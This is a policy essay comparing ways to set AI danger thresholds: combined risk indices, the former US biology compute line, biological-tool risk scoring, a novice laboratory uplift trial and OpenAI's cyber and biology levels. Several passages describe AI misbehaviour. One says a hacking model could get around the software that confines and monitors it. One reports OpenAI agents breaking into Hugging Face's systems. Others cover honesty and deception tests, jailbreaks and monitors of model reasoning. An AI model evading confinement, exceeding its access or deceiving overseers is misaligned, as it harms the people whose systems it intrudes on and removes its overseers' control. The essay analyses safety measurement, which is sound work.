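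Concordia AI partly deals with this by publishing a Capability Score and a Safety Score next to the index. It also identifies a Risk Pareto Frontier, the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, which two separate scores show more clearly than one combined figure.

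Loss of control is harder to measure than the other three domains. The platform uses honesty as one early warning sign, on the theory that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or actions. Only four models scored above 80 on MASK, a test of honesty, and 30% scored below 50. But a model that is dishonest under questioning may not be able to escape human control, so the 50% rise in the loss-of-control index is weaker evidence of danger than the rise in the cyber offence index, where some tests involve actual hacking.

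The domains diverged again in the 2026 updates. In May, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. An average over all four domains could have made this look like modest progress everywhere. In August, Concordia AI reported in the newsletter that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

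### The Center for AI Safety's average of six tests

The Center for AI Safety goes further and gives each model one overall figure. The Risk Index on its public dashboard is a plain average of six test results, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The tests are:

- a set of questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how useful a model's answers are
- Agent Red Teaming, which measures how well a model withstands jailbreaks
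- a comparison of a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on the hard academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam
- MASK, the honesty test that Concordia AI also uses
- Machiavelli, which looks for strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- TextQuests Harm, which looks for deliberately harmful actions in text adventure games.

Biology has one of the six tests, and so a sixth of the weight. Chemistry and cyber offence have no tests, though a jailbreak could get someone help with either. Overconfidence in an exam has the same weight as help with virology, though few people would call them equally dangerous.

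Refusals can offset capability completely in the virology test, much as they can in AILuminate.

The average can also conceal a serious danger. When the Center for AI Safety introduced the dashboard in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked as the safest leading model with a score of 33.6. An imaginary model that scored 100 on virology, the worst possible result, and 20 on each of the other five tests would average 33.3 and rank as slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.5. A second imaginary model that scored 0 on virology and 40 on each of the other tests would have the same average. The first model's developer should restrict its answers about viruses at once, while the second model's developer should work on its honesty and its resistance to jailbreaks.

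The Risk Index's lack of a cybersecurity test is also a practical weakness. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google acknowledged cybersecurity risks and described extra precautions. The newsletter that introduced the dashboard also mentions Anthropic's report that criminals had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate 80% to 90% of the tasks in real cyberattacks. A model can therefore rank as the safest on the index's six tests while its developer's products are already useful to attackers. The attacks weren't a test of Claude Opus 4.5, however, so they don't show that it deserved a worse rank.

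The index seems to measure something other than general capability. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the dashboard's text and vision rankings but ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second on capability and first on safety. By contrast, scores on the tests of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked general capability. An index of behaviour can therefore add information to a breadth measure, as long as it isn't treated as a measure of what a model could do without its safeguards.

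### Comparing models over time

The usual argument for an index is that it shows a trend. Each developer reports on its own models using its own tests, so readers can't compare reports from 15 companies to see who is improving. Concordia AI and the Center for AI Safety run the same tests on different developers' models, so readers can see, for instance, that DeepSeek's Risk Indices in three domains rose and later fell, while those of xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control.

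Comparisons over several years are less reliable because scores on some tests approach the maximum. In the year before Concordia AI's first report, the best score on the cyber questions of WMDP rose from 68.9 to 88.0, and the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7. Both tests have a maximum of 100, which left little room to measure further progress. The best score on CyBench, in which models try to break into practice systems, rose only from 25 to 40, so that test still had room. An average of such tests will flatten as scores on the easier ones near 100, even if models keep getting better at attacking real networks.

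The publisher can add harder tests, but then the old and new figures no longer measure the same thing. Concordia AI launched a second version of its platform in July 2026, shortly before it reported the severalfold rise, so some of that rise may come from changes to the platform. To deal with this, a publisher can run old models through the new tests and publish both series for a while.

The loss-of-control and biology indices use different tests, and neither is expressed in expected deaths or damage. A 50% rise in the first and a 38% rise in the second therefore don't mean that the danger from loss of control grew more.

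The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports trends without an index, by tracking each domain separately and comparing models with people. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models performing cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year of experience in 2023, and tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience in 2025. An official can understand that comparison without knowing how the tests were weighted. The report puts chemistry and biology under one heading, but AISI tests them with separate sets of questions, so readers can still tell them apart.

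### Informing readers or triggering duties

The two indices of existing models are meant to inform. Concordia AI says that policymakers, researchers and developers need systematic data for their decisions, and it attaches no legal consequence to a score. The Center for AI Safety likewise uses its index to rank models. Other publications can draw on the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, for example, lists the Center's benchmarks among the indicators it uses to assess companies. Rough weights are tolerable here because a drop from eighth place to ninth creates no obligations, and a reader who dislikes the average can look at the separate tests.

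A legal limit on the Risk Index would give developers an incentive to improve whichever of its six tests was easiest to improve. Suppose a law restricted every model with an index above 40 on the Center's scale, and a model scored 43. Its developer could comply by making the model less overconfident, because an 18-point improvement on that test would lower the average by 3 points. The model's answers about viruses could stay the same.

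Watson intends her score for policy, including the EU's AI Act, but it can't yet trigger any regulatory action because it has no cut-off or list of consequences. Regulators would have to add both. Choosing the consequences would be harder than setting the cut-off, because a total of 6 might come from open release, high autonomy or a great deal of compute.

Companies already organise their safeguards by danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides its report on safeguards into CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. This division combines biology and chemistry, so it is coarser than Concordia AI's but still far more specific than one total. Companies can retreat from these policies, which are not laws. According to the Future of Life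 Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached their danger limits. That is a good reason to want binding triggers and to keep independent indices, which outsiders can publish whatever the companies decide.

A regulator could sensibly use an index to choose which models to inspect first, and base developers' duties on the results in each domain. If officials insist on one number, the highest of the domain indices would be safer than the average, because a low score in chemistry couldn't offset a high one in cyber offence. They would have to name the domain alongside the number so that the developer knew which safeguards to add. They would also have to make sure that a score of 60 was about equally serious in every domain, which test percentages alone can't establish.

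## The lower US compute line for biology models

For about fifteen months, the United States had a separate reporting threshold for biology models, based on training compute rather than competence. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences (the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins), the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

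### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), imposed the same duties above either line. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how they protected the training process and the weights. If they had run red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, they also had to hand over the results. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the results had to include anything the company had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

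The rule had two stages, and the first stage used two different screens. These duties did not stop a company from training or releasing a model, and a crude threshold is easier to accept when crossing it only means paperwork.

### A risk weight in units of compute

If C is a model's training compute, the order's rule amounts to

w × C > 10^26

where w is 1,000 for models trained primarily on biological sequences and 1 for all others. Biology was the only domain with such a multiplier. Another part of the order dealt with foreigners who rent American computers to train models that could help with cyberattacks, and its provisional line was 10^26 again, with an extra condition about the size of the computing cluster. Cyber offence therefore had an implied weight of 1. Persuasion and AI research had no compute line of their own.

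The order states both numbers without deriving them. Much of the thousandfold gap probably reflects the size of the models, and it's unlikely that anyone thought biology a thousand times as dangerous as hacking. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) states that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. By that estimate, a factor of 100 corrects for size, and the remaining factor of 10 is extra caution. Hacking skill, by contrast, mostly comes with programming skill in large general models, which the ordinary line could be expected to cover.

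Small biology models also raised a particular concern. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* distinguishes them from chatbots, which mainly lower the skill an attacker needs, because some biological tools could advance the science itself and make deadlier attacks possible.

Unlike a weight in a weighted score, the multiplier left no room for compensation, because the order didn't average anything.

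### Models on either side of the line

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred biology models soon after the order came out. One, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was clearly above the line. This protein model has 100 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. But Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotech company developed it, and they finished training it before the order existed. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the line.

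The table adds later models. The ESM3 figures are those discussed in connection with the EU's AI Act. The entry for Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter genome model from the Arc Institute, is a new calculation using the rule of thumb from that discussion, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six.

| Model | Training compute | Position under the order |
|---|---|---|
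| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times above the biology line |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | about 11 times above |
| ESM3, free version | about 6.5 × 10^21 | about 15 times below |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | above 10^23 after about 420 billion tokens | very probably above, had the order survived |
| Galactica-120B | over 10^23 | probably exempt, because most of its data was text |

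The compute line covered the largest version of ESM3 but not the small one, which anyone can download and retrain. The large version is presumably more capable, so the distinction makes some sense, but a reporting duty based only on compute misses differences in who can get the model.

Epoch AI found that the compute used for biology models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over six years. At that rate, successors to the dozen models just below the line would have crossed it within about a year. That forecast soon looked too fast, because Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 followed by a notable slowdown.

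### The word "primarily"

The lower line applied only to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", and the order's reporting section doesn't explain how to measure that. Epoch AI interprets "primarily" as a majority. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained on protein and gene databases as well as text. Because biological data made up a minority of its training data, its developer probably had no duty to report.

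The same gap could exempt much larger models. Training a model with 10^25 operations typically requires around ten trillion tokens, and Epoch AI counts about seven billion known protein sequences. If each sequence is about 200 tokens long, they total 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the training data. The developer could include every known protein and remain exempt, even if the model matched a dedicated protein model above the line.

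A developer could also dilute the data on purpose. xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained on about one trillion protein tokens. Adding slightly more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text would make biological data a minority of the training set and double the compute to about 1.2 × 10^24, which is still about 80 times below the general line.

A weight that rose with the biological share would remove this jump. If b is the share of training data that consists of biological sequences, the rule could be

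C × (1 + 999b) > 10^26

A model trained entirely on sequences would still have to be reported at 10^23 operations, and one trained on none at 10^26. At 10^25 operations, a developer would have to report once biology made up about 0.9% of the data. This rule is harder to evade, but companies would have to count their biological data carefully. A sequence from wheat would count as much as one from influenza, so most of the data they counted would be harmless. According to Epoch AI, 97% of the entries in one of the main protein databases come from cellular organisms and only 2% from viruses, of which known pathogens are a subset.

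A narrower trigger could depend on data about dangerous viruses. Guerra of RAND, an American research institute, makes a related proposal in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Large new projects would produce the biological data researchers need, but under tiered access, only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most open to misuse. Axios notes that the drawback is slower science.

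### Chatbots under the other line

A chatbot learns biology mostly from textbooks, papers and other ordinary writing. These aren't sequence data, so the lower line didn't apply, however much virology the chatbot knew. Its developer had to report it to the government only if training used more than 10^26 operations. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to exceed that line. Neither reporting requirement covered GPT-4, which they list among the models estimated to exceed 10^25 operations.

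Using general compute for chatbots is reasonable, since Ren and colleagues' WMDP results suggest that larger ones know more biology. But the order set the compute level for future models, so it left out current ones regardless of what they could already do. A company's own tests can fill this gap, and OpenAI has a biology level for that purpose.

It is also becoming harder to divide models into chatbots and biological tools. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that AI agents built on language models can already choose and operate some biological tools, at least for the first steps of a task. Such an agent might fall below the 10^26 threshold and the tool below the 10^23 threshold, so neither developer would have had to report, even though a user with little training could do more with both together than with either alone. In August 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic's Claude, a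 general model, had successfully designed protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target), which researchers used to need a specialised model to do.

### Specialists that score nothing on breadth

Specialist models are common in biology, whereas System B, the cyber specialist in the worked example, was invented, and the tests of chatbots found no convincing real example. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey, lists 1,196 models released since September 2024. Some are general chatbots, but nearly half only design proteins or small molecules.

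Suppose a biology model scores 0.95 in biology and zero in the other nine domains of a breadth measure. With equal weights, its overall score is 0.095. To raise that to a cut-off of 0.5, the designer would have to weight biology ten times as heavily as each other domain, making it 53% of the total weight.

Even that assumes somebody can measure the 0.95. WMDP consists of written questions, which a model that reads and writes only protein sequences can't answer. Its biology score would be zero, like its other scores, and would stay zero under any weight. This is the strongest argument for a separate trigger. A danger that the domain tests can't detect needs a rule with its own measurement. The executive order had such a rule, though its measurement was crude.

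### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute as the best available screen for general-purpose models. It is easy to forecast and check, and hard to reduce without making the model worse. It also tracks cost, so a high line exempts small developers. But compute predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts capability, which predicts risk, and each of these relationships is loose. They therefore want a compute line to trigger reports and tests, and more precise measures of capability to determine the safeguards.

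Before drawing a compute line for a single domain, they would ask whether more compute reliably produces more dangerous models in that domain and how many developers would fall above the line. They were unsure of both answers for biology. A compute line might suit large models that learn from biological sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They found little evidence that compute matters as much for specialised tools, such as those that predict a protein's shape, and thought data quality mattered more.

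Later evidence mostly supports their doubts. In its 2026 survey, Epoch AI concludes that data limits biological AI more than compute does, and suspects that compute matters even less for misuse. Reported training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, though few developers publish it. Epoch AI has also found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the top specialised protein models, so specialised models can more easily stay under a single biology line, for reasons unrelated to danger. Of the 1,196 models, 253 are adaptations of an existing one, most often ESM-2, whose largest version was below the order's line.

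Lowering the line would require many more developers to report, most of them universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million. Since cost rises in proportion to compute, a run of 10^23 would cost about $70,000. Epoch AI's figures imply several times as much, but a well-funded laboratory could afford either amount. At 10^22, the same estimate gives $7,000, and graduate students would also have to report their runs to the government.

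Few developers check their models for risks when they have no duty to. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the models, and safeguards for 3.2%. These figures suggest that voluntary practice would be a poor substitute for a working trigger, although they don't show how many dangerous models went unexamined, since most of the models may well be harmless.

### Scoring tools by capability and access

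An alternative is to judge each tool by what it does. RAND's European branch and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried this in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the steps:

1. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, among them protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of a pathogen's properties.
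2. They searched for tools and found 1,131, from 76 countries.
3. They narrowed these to 57 of the most advanced.
4. They scored each of the 57 on its capabilities relevant to misuse, and on its maturity and availability.
5. They combined the two into a composite score and sorted the tools into three bands.

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 tools (23%) were Red, meaning high concern, and 15 (26%) were Amber, meaning they need a closer look case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria adds that over 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, are open source.

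Some Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade the immune system. Training compute would be a poor guide to this ability, because a fairly small model trained on the right viral data might predict them well. Counting availability is another advantage over the order, which treated private and freely available models alike. But it also introduces some compensation, since a dangerous tool that its developer keeps private could end up in the same band as a weaker one that anyone can download. This describes present risk fairly, but it would become wrong if the private tool leaked.

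The 23% applies only to the 57 advanced tools, not to all 1,131. Outsiders also can't check the bands because, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index doesn't disclose which finalist tools it assessed. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list of the most dangerous free tools would help attackers, but developers would have to be told that their tools were Red before a law could impose duties on them.

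The ratings also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building a successor that will continuously look for new tools, publish summaries and share the detailed assessments only with governments. It will include a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools, though RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate.

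Not everyone accepts that these tools need special rules. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on chatbots and biological tools, found much of it speculative or weak in method, and concluded that neither posed an immediate risk at the time. Many of the tools in the index are newer than that review, but its criticism of methods still applies, because a score for misuse capability is a judgement about what a tool could do, not a measurement of actual misuse.

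### Novices in a laboratory

The best measurement so far concerns chatbots. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

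For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. They used a harmless virus, and nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The main outcome measured was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

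| Outcome | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The trial was much less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

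They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence of three tasks, the estimate is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), well below the 2.9 (1.42³) that would result if the benefit compounded. The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

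More participants with chatbots than without completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those with chatbots succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The chatbots therefore probably provided a small benefit.

### What the trial means for biology's weight

The result is a good reason not to treat a heavily weighted biology test score as a measure of danger. The chatbots in the trial helped novices only modestly, even though they came from companies whose models outperform experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

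But even a modest uplift could justify a heavy weight if a success could start a pandemic. Suppose 5% of novice attempts would succeed without AI. An uplift of 1.42 times raises this to 7.1%, or 21 more successes in every thousand attempts. At the top of the interval there would be 81 more, and at the bottom 13 fewer. To estimate expected harm, a regulator would have to multiply the change in the success rate by the number of attempts and the deaths from each success, neither of which the trial measured.

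Weighting domains means comparing them, so a regulator who wants to know whether biology should count for more than cyber offence needs a similar measurement for cyber offence, in the same unit.

The trial has little bearing on the 10^23 line because it didn't test whether protein or genome models make an expert more dangerous, which is the main worry about them. It also tested separate skills under simplified conditions. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the chatbots were from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

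### After the revocation

The entry for *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the order as defunct. The state laws that followed kept its general compute threshold but not the lower one for biology models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of a foundation model requires generality. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. SB 53 does count expert-level help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks that large developers must address, but only for models that already meet its compute and generality requirements.

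Congress doesn't appear to have restored the lower line. Federal policy has instead focused more on the companies that make DNA to order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomes the Trump administration's 2025 plan for treating the screening of these orders as a key safeguard. Screening works whatever kind of model the customer used, or if they used none. But a customer can split a dangerous sequence into fragments and order them from different companies, so the plan calls for the companies to share data about suspicious customers. For a genome model like Evo 2, which is too small and too specialised for either state law to cover, this screening may be the first check anyone makes.

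## OpenAI's cyber and biology levels

A developer can test its own models for danger instead of inferring it from training compute. OpenAI tests one domain at a time, and its decisions since 2025 show how separate triggers work in practice. Under its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI never adds the categories into a total.

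### What the levels mean

OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must also be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it didn't fit these criteria.

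| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | lets experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or produces a threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
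| What OpenAI must have | sufficient safeguards before release | sufficient safeguards during development as well |

The High level for biology measures uplift, or how much more a novice can do with the model than with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, the threshold doesn't rise as public chatbots improve, whereas the EU's standard for high-impact capabilities changes as the best models improve.

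A model at High in biology needs strong protection against theft and, before release, against misuse. A model at High in cybersecurity needs the same protections, and OpenAI must also guard against harmful actions by the model itself before using it widely inside the company. A skilled hacking model that can work alone for long periods might get around the software that confines and monitors it, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. OpenAI therefore requires more safeguards at High in cybersecurity than at High in biology, which amounts to weighting the two domains by risk, with safeguards instead of points.

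OpenAI also gives biology tests priority within its biology and chemistry category and uses them as the indicator for the whole category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore stay below the High level. Concordia AI avoids that problem by using separate indices for the two sciences.

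To find a model's level, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, so refusals can't hide what the model knows. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can then ask for deeper studies, such as attacks by experts or laboratory trials. The group judges all the evidence together, so no single score decides the level.

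OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, let safeguards offset capability. The company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version rates capability separately from safeguards, so a model that refuses every dangerous request can still be rated High.

### The first High decisions

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research a question in many steps, operate a web browser and run code. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry. This is a weaker claim than finding that the agent had crossed the threshold, but the same safeguards applied. OpenAI's biology tests covered five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release, and how well a model could work with relevant tools.

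Only some of these safeguards were specific to biology. OpenAI can aim refusals and filters at questions about pathogens without restricting other work. But the High level also requires better security against theft, which has to cover the whole model because a thief who copies it gets all of its skills.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* describes a pilot scheme for trusted access to cyber capabilities and $10 million in free API credits. The scheme concerned who could use the model for security work, which is narrower than a general restriction.

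Within five months, the High level spread from one programming model to a whole product line. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a general-purpose model first received the High cyber safeguards in March. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three models of a new family, including the cheapest, at High in both cyber and biology, so the level no longer distinguished between models in that family. None of the three reached High in self-improvement.

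### GPT-6 Astra at Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early test results and expert opinion, it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) compares this to the company's approach to biology in 2025. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

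Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model of the previous family. Experts also tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and in each case it found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

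This evidence is far more direct than a multiple-choice test like WMDP. But the first definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the published results come from browsers and an operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that the skill would carry over to other systems. That judgement was cautious, but a company that wanted to avoid legal duties could argue that two or three systems aren't "many".

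OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI restricted advanced cyber work, at first to a small group of testers and later to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also relies on separate filters and monitoring.

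Some effects went well beyond cyber work. Automatic monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, and OpenAI warned users that they might interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious link to security. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring in the company's research adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. The cyber level was only one cause of these delays. OpenAI cited Astra's early results and also a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

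Astra also exposed a gap in the framework. At Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This threshold is much less useful if the company has to decide how to respond after a model has reached it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already pointed out that the company hadn't worked out its response to this level. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the revision as future work. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and two weeks later judged Astra's safeguards sufficient.

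### Decisions in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In early November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI classified this model as Critical in cyber too, and at first offered it only to selected, approved customers. GPT-6 Cyber was trained as a specialist, but unlike the invented System B, it comes from a very broad model, so a breadth measure would probably cover it as well.

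GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for each tracked category, and separate biology tests for the High and Critical levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the resulting levels, and the table compares them with those of the earlier Sol model.

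| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | High | High | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | High | Critical | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | High | Critical | High |

Adding the levels together would lose some of this information. If High counted as 1 point and Critical as 2, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 2. A model at Critical in cyber and below High elsewhere would also score 2, but unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, it would need safeguards during development.

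Accounts differ on how confined the November response was. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* claims that with GPT-6.2 the company began openly selling the kind of cyber capability it had reserved for vetted teams two weeks earlier. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports OpenAI's reply that the public version has stricter limits and that access to its cyber functions requires a separate check. Both can be true, since anyone can buy the model, but what a buyer gets from it depends on how well the filters work.

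In biology, outside testers saw less change. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed results compared with earlier models, and no clear increase in capability. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes some of the card's exploratory tests. OpenAI asked the model to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and Sequitur Research had it carry out simulated laboratory work. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the models should be rated Critical in biology, but isn't confident, and would worry more if they were not already rated Critical in cyber. The safeguards for cyber only partly cover biology, because security against theft protects against both dangers but a filter for hacking requests doesn't block questions about pathogens.

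### The AI Security Institute's network attacks

AISI runs its own simulated attacks on networks, which provide a partial check on OpenAI's cyber levels. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, and a model succeeds only if it completes all of them. AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 runs in April 2026 and 6 in 10 in May. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the true success rate had been 45% both times, a gap of three or more successes would still have appeared about a quarter of the time.

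Because the task has 32 steps, a small improvement on each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would require a 96.3% success rate per step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. A breadth measure that tested single steps would show a gain of about 0.02, which would hardly affect the total even with a risk weight of 6, although an attacker's chance of success would double. Whole-task tests are therefore much better than tests of component skills for setting a cyber trigger.

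Later in the year AISI introduced Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that took five months to build and has no planted route for an attacker. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and that a typical run cost about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

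These results match OpenAI's levels, since both models at Critical passed and the one at High failed. The match is encouraging, but three models are a small sample and AISI was not testing OpenAI's definition. UNIAN adds that the simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, with no cloud services, real users or security staff watching for intruders. AISI also tested versions without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is appropriate for measuring capability but is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the test network was probably better protected than many real ones.

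### Matching evidence to safeguards

One reason to use separate triggers is that people can see what activated them. An official can look at Astra's attacks on a browser and ask whether they justify the Critical level, but couldn't do that with a single weighted score.

The other advantage is that a result in one domain shows what to repair. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without its external filters, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every request in that test. The full product had refused them throughout, so users were probably never exposed to the fault. But the fault could easily have gone unnoticed in a single index, since the model's biology scores had barely changed and only one layer of one set of safeguards was affected.

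For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in late 2024 about 98 statements on thresholds. The experts generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, based on different measures such as capability, compute and estimated harm. They also agreed that each type should serve its own purpose, so crossing one might lead to closer study and crossing another to a halt in development. They widely agreed that training compute alone shouldn't decide whether a risk is unacceptable. They were unsure how many tiers there should be, and several thought the best number depends on context.

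The survey is weaker evidence on weighting because none of its 98 statements proposed adding domains together in a weighted total for the experts to accept or reject. Schuett and colleagues also warn that they never directly asked the experts whether thresholds are appropriate, and so may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

### Levels that the company sets and judges

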